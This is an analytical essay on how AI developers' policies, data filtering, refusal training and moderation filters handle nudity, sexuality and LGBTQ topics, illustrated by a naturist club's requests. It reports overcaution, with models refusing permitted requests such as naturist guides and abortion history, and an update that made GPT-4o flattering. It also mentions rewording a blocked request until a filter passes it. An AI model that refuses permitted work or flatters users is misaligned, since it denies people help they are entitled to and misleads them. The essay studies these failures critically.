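OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, contain no general ban on nudity or erotica. OpenAI forbids customers to use its services for sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, child sexual abuse material, sexualising anyone under 18, or sexual roleplay involving minors. Customers also may not expose minors to sexual content or use a real person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic.

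OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists only one change close to the subject of nudity and sexuality, a clarification of the protections for children and teenagers. The other changes concern training rival models, high-stakes decisions, national security and firms that resell access.

A naturist federation that built an assistant for its clubs would therefore not breach the policies merely by having it discuss naked adults. But the model may still refuse to produce content that the policies allow. For example, it could decline to write explicit scenes for a publisher of erotic fiction that had accepted the terms, because the Model Spec's ban applies to deployers as well.

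Customers also agree not to circumvent OpenAI's safeguards. If a filter blocks the secretary's illustration and she keeps rewording the request until it goes through, OpenAI could treat this as a violation and restrict her account. Customers can appeal if they think OpenAI has enforced a policy wrongly, but blocking an illustration may not count as enforcement.

OpenAI can grant approved partners case-by-case exceptions to its usage policies after considering who they are, what they plan to do and what safeguards they have. These exceptions resemble Meta's allowances and would probably favour similar organisations. OpenAI gives national security and law enforcement as its example. A small club is unlikely to become a partner, and an exception would not help it much because the usage policies do not forbid the club's picture.

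### Anthropic's permissions and their limit

Anthropic's contract is stricter than the January 2026 constitution by Askell and colleagues. Under the constitution, deployers can widen or narrow Claude's defaults and decide how far users can adjust them. A deployer can, for example, ask for violent scenes in a product for fiction writers. Claude should scrutinise a request to unlock a behaviour more than a request to be more careful, so a religious community that wants tighter rules will have an easier time than a kink community that wants looser ones. The constitution's only absolute prohibition about sexual material concerns child sexual abuse.

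Anthropic's constitution describes how deployers can adjust Claude, but their changes must comply with Anthropic's usage policy. The version that took effect in September 2025 bans sexually explicit content, including depictions of sex acts, content related to sexual fetishes or fantasies, and erotic chats. A deployer therefore cannot unlock erotica through its instructions, even for a site that admits only adults.

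Read literally, the clause on fetishes could cover a rope-safety handout for a lawful kink workshop, although the handout depicts no sex act and is meant to prevent injuries. Anthropic probably did not intend to ban safety advice, but a cautious deployer might avoid the subject. The policy restricts naturists less, because a guide to non-sexual nudity is not sexually explicit.

### Google, xAI and Meta

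These three companies explain less about who can change which rule. They also revise their policies often, so a rule from 2025 may no longer apply.

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app rule out erotic content and explicit depictions of sexual body parts, though the company takes context into account. The purpose test suits naturists well, because material such as rules about sitting on towels isn't written for sexual gratification. The reference to body parts is less helpful to them, because it concerns what a picture shows. Deployers who use Gemini through Google's API can adjust how readily a filter blocks sexually explicit material, but they cannot turn off the protections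 for children.

xAI, which makes Grok, has been the most permissive of the five towards adults. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 prohibited pornographic depictions of people's likenesses and the sexualisation of children, without a general ban on erotica. Instructions that it published for Grok in late 2025 placed no restriction on fictional sexual content about adults. In January 2026, after users had made Grok undress women in photographs, the company restricted edits that put real people in revealing clothing. A permissive rule on invented adults had done nothing to protect people who had never agreed to appear in a picture.

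Meta lets others download and run its Llama models. Llama's acceptable use policy prohibits sexual solicitation, sexual violence and the illegal supply of obscene material to minors, but has no general ban on erotica involving adults. Deployers can also retrain a downloaded model, so in practice they have most of the control over what it writes. This does not apply to Meta AI, the assistant Meta runs in its own apps.

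| Rules | Information | Fiction | Images | Roleplay with adults | Who can loosen them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 Spec | Allowed, even if frank | No erotica unless the context suits it | As for fiction; non-sexual nudity not addressed | As for fiction | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Allowed, with some doubt about fetishes | No explicit sex | Claude does not generate images | No erotic chats | Anthropic |
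| Google, 2024 policy and Gemini guidelines | Allowed for educational and similar purposes | No erotica, with artistic exceptions | As for fiction; no explicit depiction of sexual body parts | As for fiction | Google; deployers can adjust one filter |
| xAI, 2025 policy and instructions | No general ban | Allowed for adult characters | No pornographic likenesses of people | No general ban | xAI |
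| Meta, Llama policy | No general ban | No general ban | Llama writes text only | No general ban, but no solicitation | Largely whoever runs the model |

### The lake club's three requests

The visitor guide should be acceptable under every developer's rules. Its frankest passage, about erections, is practical information and much milder than the sex education that OpenAI requires its models to provide. A refusal would be over-refusal under OpenAI's rules, and almost certainly under the other developers' rules.

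The photography policy is an even easier case because it protects people's privacy. The written rules allow it but do not specify what it should say. None of the five companies has published a default that tells its model to prefer a naturist club's strict approach to consent over a hotel's looser one. The secretary should therefore state the club's rules, or at least ask the model to check what naturist organisations do.

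Most of the companies' rules leave it unclear whether the illustration is allowed. OpenAI's usage policies contain no general ban on a picture of invented adults swimming and reading. Under OpenAI's rules, the picture is not obviously erotica, and it might qualify as artistic if it were. That makes a reasonable case for drawing it, but OpenAI has not confirmed this reading. Google's test of purpose favours allowing the picture, but its concern with body parts favours refusing it. xAI's rules do not clearly prohibit it if every figure is an adult and none resembles a real person. Claude or a Llama model could write a brief for a human illustrator.

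Refusals are also hard to judge when the Spec gives no answer. OpenAI says it publishes the Spec partly so that people can tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". If ChatGPT refuses the train story, the user can look up the rule and see that OpenAI intended the refusal, but the secretary has no way to check this if it refuses the beach request. She has no clause to cite in a complaint, and anyone counting over-refusals would first have to decide what the policy means.

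OpenAI could fix this by adding one worked example about non-sexual nudity. It has argued that explicit rules remain useful even as models become more intelligent, because intelligence alone does not determine which values should take priority, and because people can debate a written rule. If OpenAI rejected the beach picture because of the danger to real people, naturists could at least dispute that reason.

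### How closely models follow the rules

A favourable rule helps only if the model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' published specifications. An automated system generated prompts for each statement, collected the models' answers and had other models judge them. The study focused on whether a developer's model satisfied the developer's own rules when the judge also came from that developer. This is a modest requirement, since the judge might share the model's blind spots. Even so, the study found inconsistencies, with compliance gaps of up to 20 percent between developers.

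*SpecEval* also recounts how an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Model Spec prohibits. OpenAI traced the problem partly to an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which pushed the model toward flattery even though the written rule had not changed.

In March 2026, OpenAI published its own measurements in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which tested six models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Spec. Each conversation came with a brief description of what would count as compliance, checked by a researcher. GPT-5 Thinking graded every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median grade was at least 6.

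| Model | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models generally did better, although part of the improvement may be because the Spec changed after OpenAI trained the older ones. The best model still failed about one test in nine. Some of those failures were probably minor, since even a grade of 5 out of 7 counted as a failure. But the best model was also the grader, and a model may give higher grades to answers like its own.

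These figures are weak evidence of how the models handle sex or nudity. Guo and Wolfe did not publish a separate result for the erotica rule, and 596 conversations across 225 clauses average fewer than three per clause. With three conversations, a model that refused one legitimate request would appear to fail a third of the time. The tests used only simple, everyday text requests, so they did not cover pictures such as the club's. OpenAI has since released several newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

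OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Spec. The company usually writes the document for behaviour it expects to achieve within about three months, so training can lag behind. Training can also teach something unintended, or teach the right answer for a reason that fails in a new situation. No training process covers every unusual request that real users make. A naturist club's request for a visitor guide is one such request, so average compliance on ordinary requests probably overstates how reliably the club will get what the rules allow.

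Deployers' rules are even harder to check. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* leaves open whether deployers should publish specifications and evidence of compliance, as developers have begun to do. Until they do, if the campsite firm's assistant drops a paragraph from the secretary's guide, she may never learn that the firm had asked for family-friendly answers.

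## How training teaches a model to refuse

Every developer's written rules appear to allow the lake club's visitor guide, but whether the secretary gets a good one depends on how the developer trained the model. Before pretraining, developers discard many web pages, which limits what the model can learn about naturists. Later they train the model on examples of refusals, which may lead it to refuse to share what it did learn.

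### The pages developers throw away

The best-documented example is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web text from April 2019 that researchers used to train early language models such as T5. Its makers deleted every page that contained even one word from a blocklist. The list came from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, which wrote it to keep embarrassing words out of its search suggestions. Shutterstock acknowledges in *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* that the choices are subjective and vary between cultures. In C4, a poorly chosen entry removed whole pages rather than a single search suggestion.

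Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared the corpus with and without blocklist filtering. The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. They sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

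Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample was small, so the percentages are rough, and most of the pages were the kind the list was meant to remove. Still, a model trained on C4 missed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay life.

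The researchers did not count naturist pages, but the blocklist included the word "sex", so it would have removed a club's page for assuring newcomers that nudity has nothing to do with sex.

Some later datasets avoid this problem by filtering websites by address instead of by their words. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) filters adult material by web address alone, using a list of 4.6 million banned domains, to avoid removing too much text about minorities, law and medicine. A naturist etiquette page can pass this filter whatever its wording, provided that its domain isn't on the list. But whoever compiles the list may have a different purpose from the developer's. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) identifies adult sites with a blocklist that schools commonly use to control internet access. A school might reasonably block a naturist club's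 website, but that is a poor reason to exclude the club's rules on towel use from a language model's training data.

Other developers score each document with a classifier. For the open model *Apertus* (2025), developers removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. Because this removes the same share of text however clean the web is in each language, a borderline page may be kept in one language and removed in another.

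Sexual word lists also treat text about some groups differently from text about others. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters, including the C4 list, on web sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4% of those about women and 47.3% of those about men.

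These figures cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they are not removal rates for all writing about transgender people. Among the flagged sentences, sexual vocabulary was more often the reason when the sentence was about a transgender person. A list of racist and misogynist slurs showed the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5% of the transgender sentences and 5.7% of the others. Two linguistics students read a sample and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure may overstate the filters' usual error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

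All of these are openly documented filters, and the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini may work differently.

### Bodies an image generator never learned to draw

Filtering has a more visible effect on image generators. *No Safe Dose* (2026) varied the share of unsafe pictures in the training data. The amount of nudity and sexual content in the output depended strongly on that share, while the amount of hate and self-harm content barely changed. Across all categories, the share of unsafe output rose from about 16% with no unsafe pictures in the data to about 20% when they made up 1.2% of it.

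According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and people who wanted to make sexual pictures found the result unhelpful. After a backlash, the company appears to have reversed the decision for a model it released in July 2023, and sexual use rose again. Changes in the models' design may also have contributed to the rise.

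The lake club's illustration could therefore come out badly even from a generator with no rule against it, and how badly may depend on the cut-off the developer used to filter training images. *MONET* (2026), an open image dataset, was filtered with three detectors for sexual content. Two of them produce a continuous score, and every image above a cut-off was discarded. One of the cut-offs was tuned by hand. The paper's examples change gradually from clearly safe to explicit, with no obvious gap for the cut-off. A photograph of people reading naked on a beach presumably scores in the middle, so a small adjustment could decide whether the generator learns from any such pictures.

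### Why refusal spreads beyond pornography

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Preference training reinforces this when annotators, or an AI model standing in for them, mark down answers to requests the model should have refused. The model then refuses similar requests more often, but nobody specifies exactly what counts as similar.

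If every training request containing the word "nude" asks for pornography and is refused, the model could learn to refuse pornography or to refuse anything containing that word. Both rules fit the examples equally well, so the examples don't favour the narrower one. The difference appears only after training, when someone makes a harmless request that contains the word, such as for help with a naturist club's towel policy. Developers can prevent this by including such requests in training with helpful answers, but they have to anticipate them first. Kink educators and sexual health nurses face the same problem because their work requires words that pornography also uses.

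Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that the form of the example refusals makes the problem worse. Most refusals in safety training data start with a stock sentence, such as an apology for being unable to help, and then give a reason. They fine-tuned four small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only how the refusals were written. When they then asked safe questions that look like harmful ones, one model that had received the usual training refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

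| Refusals in the training data (Llama-3.1-8B) | Safe look-alike questions answered |
|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then a reason | 39% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% |
| Reason only | 71% |
| Reason that names the specific act | 80% |

In all four versions, the model complied with at most 6% of the harmful requests. Kim and Kim think a stock sentence, repeated after many different requests, teaches the model to react to surface words. A specific reason gives the model a better basis for deciding when to refuse. A training example that refused to write a story because it depicts a sex act would at least suggest why a towel policy is different.

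The questions in this test were not about nudity, and a commercial developer uses far more data than 256 safety examples. But the experiment shows that developers can reduce false refusals without making the model answer many more harmful requests, which weakens the argument that safety requires over-refusal.

When refusals spread, their wording presumably spreads too. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. Some refusals cited the model's own rules, and others described the request as wrong, which puts the blame on the person asking. Most of the models mainly gave the second kind. That may be fair to someone who wants help with a crime, but if the club's secretary gets the same wording, she receives a moral judgement on naturism along with the refusal.

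### Suppressed knowledge and biased answers

A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* by comparing 26 models' answers with opinion surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They put 864 survey questions to the models, in some versions asking how a person from a given country would answer. They classed 29 questions as sensitive because safety training often targets their subjects, which include homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance.

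An answer's accuracy depends on its distance from the national survey average:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| ÷ (highest option − lowest option)

In Libya, for instance, people asked whether homosexuality is justifiable answered 1.1 on average, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A model that answers 1 scores 1 − 0.1/9, or about 0.99.

When a model refused, the researchers took the probabilities it had assigned to each permitted answer at the point where the refusal began. They rescaled these to add up to 1 and used them as weights to average the answers. For example, if a model gave answer 1 a 3% chance, answer 2 a 1% chance and the start of an apology almost all the rest, its hidden answer would be 1.25.

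On the sensitive questions, these hidden answers were slightly more accurate than the models' open answers, at 0.718 against 0.690. Zahraei and colleagues call this the "alignment veto", meaning that safety training blocks an answer the model has already formed. They could also raise or lower the refusal rate by intervening on a model's internal activity, and when they lowered it, the model gave its hidden answer.

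Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, so researchers can see when refusals appear. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo, one of these models, failed to answer 9% of the sensitive questions after fine-tuning on examples, 19% after preference training and 36% after a final round of reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67, which suggests that training was not erasing what the model knew.

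Zahraei and colleagues therefore divide failures into suppression, where the model holds a fairly accurate answer but refuses to give it, and representational bias, where it readily gives a wrong one. They classed 11 of the 29 questions as suppression and 9 as bias, and considered the other 9 satisfactory. They present LGBTQ+ questions as typical of suppression and gender equality questions as typical of bias, but their averages by topic support only part of this claim.

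| Topic (number of questions) | Accuracy when answered | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic violence (3) | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Racial and ethnic tolerance (3) | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Religious tolerance (6) | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| LGBTQ+ (3) | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Gender equality (8) | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Social stigma (2) | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Other (4) | 0.79 | 0.35 |

Models refused LGBTQ+ questions almost twice as often as questions about gender equality, although the LGBTQ+ figure comes from only three questions. When they answered, they were equally inaccurate on both topics. Their handling of domestic violence looks like a better example of suppression, because they often refused those questions but were accurate when they answered.

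The evidence for hidden knowledge in general is also modest. The gap in accuracy is small, and it vanished when the researchers used a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, although a comparison of the full range of answers still favoured the hidden ones. Human annotators also checked 500 responses that the automated judge had labelled as refusals and found a real answer in 27% of them. Correcting for these errors reduced the average gap in refusal rates between sensitive and harmless questions from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points across all the models. The problem is not inevitable, since GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than harmless ones and answered the sensitive ones more accurately than any other model.

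"Accurate" here means close to the national average, so a model can be accurate about a country and still override the norms of its minorities. Releasing the hidden answer about Libya, for example, would usefully show a user what most Libyans think of homosexuality, but not what gay Libyans expect of one another.

The distinction is still useful to the lake club because the two failures need different remedies. If the model learned naturist etiquette but refuses to write about it, the developer can correct the refusal training, and rewording the request may help in the meantime. If filters removed most of the etiquette pages from the training data, allowing the model to answer won't help, because it has little information beyond what the secretary provides.

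### Refusals by date and by group

A model may refuse a request in September that it answered in August. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked several models to reproduce 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the requests and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. But in the week of September 2, 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, although OpenAI had announced no change.

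The increase came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and GPT-5 gave reasons such as "detailed medical instructions or dosages". GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose to 30% about a week later. To check whether this was chance, Dai and colleagues ran some of the requests 100 times each. "History of abortion" was refused every time, and an unrelated page on skilled workers was never refused. A page on anti-abortion movements, which had not been refused before, was now refused 75 times. The Texas legislature was passing a bill on abortion pills that week, but only the timing connects it to the change.

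Repeating a long encyclopedia page is an unusual request, and GPT-4.1 cited length in about 70% of its refusals. The overall refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to how often models refuse ordinary questions. The sudden change on a single subject is more informative, because the task and the pages stayed the same.

Refusal rates also vary with the group a request mentions. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) adapted 800 harmful prompts, such as requests for insulting stereotypes, from an existing dataset and inserted the names of 41 groups in turn. It tested three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Among the gender groups, the models on average refused prompts targeting transgender men or transgender women most often and prompts targeting men or women least often. GPT-4o on its own showed no significant difference.

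These results bear on lawful requests only indirectly. A model should refuse to insult transgender people, and the fault is that it insults others more readily. But if the word "transgender" itself makes a refusal more likely, transgender users could be hurt, for instance when someone asks about recovering from top surgery. Khorramrouz and Levy did not test harmless requests, so their results don't show whether this happens.

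None of these results gives a refusal rate for a naturist visitor guide, a rope-safety handout for a kink workshop or a sex education lesson. The abortion pages come closest to sexual health. A researcher could easily test this directly by asking many times for a visitor guide for a naturist club and for a rowing club, then comparing the refusals and warnings. If 60 requests for the naturist guide produced no refusals, the true rate would probably be below 5%. The researcher would have to repeat the test after every announced model update and, given what happened with abortion, between announced updates too.

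## How filters judge text and bodies

Even if a model can describe naturist etiquette accurately and wouldn't refuse to, a filter can still block what the lake club asked for. A product may use several filters, and the secretary gets her illustration only if it passes all of them. A text filter may check her request before the model receives it and the answer before she sees it, while an image filter checks the finished picture.

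### Scores and thresholds

A filter scores each piece of content, usually from 0 to 1, in several categories, such as "sexual", "hate" and "violence". It blocks the content if any score is above the threshold for that category.

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three filters for NSFW ("not safe for work") images in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*. Two of the filters use a threshold of 0.7, so they would block a beach scene that scores 0.72 and allow one that scores 0.68, even if a person could hardly tell them apart.

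Sometimes the deployer chooses the threshold. Discourse, which makes forum software, lets each forum set its own thresholds for categories such as "porn" and "sexy" and decide whether the software flags posts automatically. A naturist forum could raise these thresholds. The secretary, who uses a finished image generator, has to accept the setting chosen by the company that provides it.

Lowering the threshold catches more pornography but also blocks more lawful pictures, and raising it does the reverse. Developers tend to set it low where a miss would be very serious. *mOSCAR* (2024), a collection of web pages for training models, excludes any page with an image that scored above 0.4 on a classifier for child sexual abuse material, a threshold chosen to miss less at the expense of more false alarms.

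A badly placed threshold can make a fairly good filter perform badly. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services on 7,800 statements about minorities, half of them hateful. Google's Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Its scores would still rank a random hateful statement above a random harmless one about 83% of the time, but the threshold was too high for this material.

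The usual measure of a filter, its overall accuracy, says little about a small community. Suppose a filter checks a million images, with these invented figures:

| Kind of image | Number | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 979,000 | 9,790 blocked (1%) |
| Pornographic | 20,000 | 1,000 let through (5%) |
| Lawful, non-sexual nude | 1,000 | 600 blocked (60%) |

The filter makes 11,390 mistakes, so it is 98.9% accurate, but naturists lose most of their pictures. Sparing every lawful nude would raise accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, while cutting the error rate on ordinary images from 1% to 0.9% would raise it by about 0.1 points. A team that works to improve accuracy therefore has little reason to think about naturists.

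Changing the threshold doesn't help naturists much either. Suppose a higher threshold halved the share of lawful nudes blocked, to 30%, and doubled the share of pornography missed, to 10%. The filter would block 300 fewer nudes but let through another 1,000 pornographic images. A developer might accept that on a site for adults, but probably not in a product that children use. To help naturists without letting through more pornography, the developer needs a filter that is better at telling the two apart.

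About 35% of the images that this invented filter blocks are not pornographic, and real filters can do as badly. *mOSCAR* reports that 63.4% of 1,000 removed images it inspected were explicit, although some of the others may have been removed only because they shared a page with an explicit image. An older image filter tested for *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of AI-generated pictures, did worse, as only 31.5% of the images it flagged were explicit.

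### Text by and about LGBTQ people

A better test compares error rates between groups. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) divides the share of acceptable text about a group that a service wrongly flags by the share of all acceptable text that it wrongly flags. A result of 1 means the service wrongly flags text about that group at the average rate. By the same measure, the lawful nudes in the invented example would score about 57.

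Proebsting and colleagues applied such measures to five services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using online comments and summaries of films and television episodes. The services wrongly flagged text about seven of nine groups, including LGBT people, more often than other text. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The reasons for the flags followed stereotypes. The services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, and text about either LGBT or straight people as sexual. Mentioning sexual orientation may therefore raise the sexual score, but overall the services wrongly flagged text about LGBT people more often than text about straight people.

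A group's texts might be harder to judge, so Hartmann and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They swapped a word for a majority group with one for a minority and kept the rest of the sentence the same. Words for LGBTQ people raised the hate score in every service and every sample, more than words for any other group. The word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average. After an increase of that size, a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would block a harmless sentence that had scored 0.5.

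The same services missed much of the veiled hatred aimed at LGBTQ people because it contained no slur or group name to trigger them. LGBTQ users thus lose harmless posts and still see hostile ones. A higher threshold for removing posts would save more harmless ones but also let more hostile ones through. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in the word-swapping test, so the problem is at least partly avoidable. Hartmann and colleagues ran these tests in 2024, and the services may have changed since.

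Newer systems still often misjudge speech by community members. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems based on language models, with Perspective for comparison, on 300 social media posts that contained one of three slurs, including an anti-gay one. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or reclaimed it as a friendly or proud term among themselves. The systems' agreement with these judgments ranged from slightly worse than chance to weak (−0.10 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the instructions.

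One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but it was designed for chatbot requests, not social media posts. The comparison is also slightly unfair to all the systems, because annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, information a filter usually lacks.

These tests mostly concern hate speech, so they are only indirect evidence about sexual content. They do show that a filter can react to a word that a community uses about itself. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems in *Model-Dependent Moderation* and found that what counts as hate speech depends heavily on which system a platform picks.

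### Nude art and women's faces

The most relevant test on pictures comes from ELLIS Alicante, a research institute in Spain. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) ran three publicly available filters on 143 contemporary artworks that showed nudity and that social media or other online platforms had censored, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. They also tried CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions.

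| Filter | Censored art wrongly flagged | WikiArt nudes wrongly flagged | Pornography caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |
| CLIP with text labels | 15.3% | 2.1% | 82.8% |

Private Detector, the dating app Bumble's filter, seems the most lenient towards art of the first three, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. It was more permissive towards nudity in general and no better at recognising art. NudeNet beat OpenNSFW2 on all three measures, so some filters separate art from pornography better than others.

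The 143 censored works are a selection of difficult cases, so their error rates would overstate the problem for nude art in general. The WikiArt figures are a better guide. Neither collection contains snapshots from a naturist beach, so the 60% in the invented example remains a guess.

NudeNet and Private Detector wrongly flagged female nudes more often than male ones (roughly 8% against 5%), while OpenNSFW2 wrongly flagged both at about the same rate. Style also affected the results. All three filters flagged 11 of the 53 paintings by Zinaida Serebriakova, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani.

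The bias extends to women who are not nude. Leu and colleagues used only images that were safe for work, so every flag was a mistake. In the worst case, a filter flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of those of men. Many of the women were eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. A woman's face was often the part of a picture that most influenced the score, even when a man beside her was showing much more skin. The filters flagged few men, and many of those had features that people associate with femininity or gender nonconformity. That is a worrying sign for transgender users, although the study did not measure the error rate for them.

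The same filter flagged 8.4% of pictures of people with lighter skin and 1.9% of those with darker skin. Leu and colleagues advise caution because they had about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. The result doesn't support the idea that these filters flag darker skin more often, but it also doesn't show how they would treat a picture of a bare-chested Himba woman.

The evidence on body type is thinner. Early filters measured the proportion of skin-coloured pixels, and Riccio and colleagues note that this could cause the filters to mistake pictures of people in bikinis for pornography, especially people with larger bodies. In a separate study, *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) asked five image generators for a picture of "an obese person". Two made the picture and then withheld it as unsafe. One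 prompt cannot show how often this happens, and a proper test would compare people of different sizes in the same clothes and poses.

The image generators blocked the word "nude" more consistently than they blocked nude images. They rejected every prompt that contained "nude" or a related word, including one for visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. But some drew a nude Venus when the prompt asked for a new version of Botticelli's painting and left out the word. OpenAI's and Midjourney's guidelines at the time prohibited even non-explicit nudity, so their filters at least roughly followed them. Stability AI's guidelines mentioned only explicit nudity, so its refusal of the museum scene looks like over-refusal. Four of the five generators also blocked a request for a breastfeeding baby, but none blocked one for a mafia boss. The companies have since replaced many of these systems.

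### What the picture does not show

Retraining the older filters on more art did not solve the problem. Riccio and colleagues gave all three filters extra examples of classical nudes and pornography, and afterwards each classified more than 95% of both correctly. But each passed around 60% of the 143 censored works, a drop of about 20 percentage points for Private Detector. The researchers concluded that the pixels alone may not contain enough information.

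A photograph of two naked people on a beach could come from a club newsletter, a pornographic website or a stolen phone. A caption might explain its purpose, and a location tag might show that people ordinarily undress there. Neither proves that the people agreed to its publication, a problem that is worst with sexualised images of real people. An image filter that receives only the picture must classify it from poses, faces and skin alone. The secretary's request for the club's illustration supplies much of the missing context, including that the adults are fictional and the picture is for a naturist website, but this helps only if the filter receives the request. Even then, a developer has reason to be wary, because someone who wanted pornography could write the same description.

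CLIP makes limited use of words. Riccio and colleagues wrote five phrases for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity", and five for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity", and classified each picture by the phrases it most resembled. This method wrongly flagged less art than any of the three older filters, but it caught less pornography than two of them. The pornography it missed mostly showed women in refined poses and careful lighting, so CLIP was probably recognising the look of art. A naturist's holiday snapshot has no such posing or lighting, and none of the ten phrases described people simply swimming without clothes. A deployer could add one that does, but Riccio and colleagues did not test whether that would work.

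The wording of a filter's categories matters as much as the technology. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined an imaginary filter for "sexually explicit" images. They thought the most important stage was defining the problem, when someone decides what "sexually explicit" means and whose norms it reflects. A filter with a single "unsafe" category for nudity and pornography cannot treat them differently, however accurately it processes the caption.

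The social network Bluesky has separate labels for nudity and pornography. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models that read images and text together could apply Bluesky's rules better than its own moderation system. They labelled 4,000 posts by hand for comparison. Of 1,000 random posts, 27 broke a rule. Bluesky's system had caught about 3 of these and wrongly flagged no others. The best model, Gemini 3.5, caught about 18 but wrongly flagged about 15 others.

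Gemini scored 0.60 on F1, which combines how many violations a system finds with how many of its flags are correct, while Bluesky's system scored 0.22. But the improvement came from finding more violations, which does little to help a community whose main complaint is wrongful blocking. The results were more encouraging on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled as violations. People judged 163 of those labels to be wrong, and based on the reported rates, Gemini would have repeated about 110 of those mistakes.

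Giving the models detailed rules and exceptions, rather than just label names, roughly halved the number of posts they flagged. This suggests that a written exception for non-sexual nudity could help, but the study gives no separate error rate for nudity, and its figures include rudeness and threats. Even with the full rules, two of the models often disagreed about adult images, with one labelling them "sexual" and the other "porn". If capable models with the same instructions disagree on that distinction, naturists cannot yet count on them to make a finer one.

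### When a generator blocks a request

Meta's reviewers can look again at a removed post because it still exists, though appeals may be slow. Users usually have no comparable procedure when an image generator blocks their request. The image may never have existed, or the company may have made it and withheld it, in which case the user would be appealing a decision about an image she has not seen.

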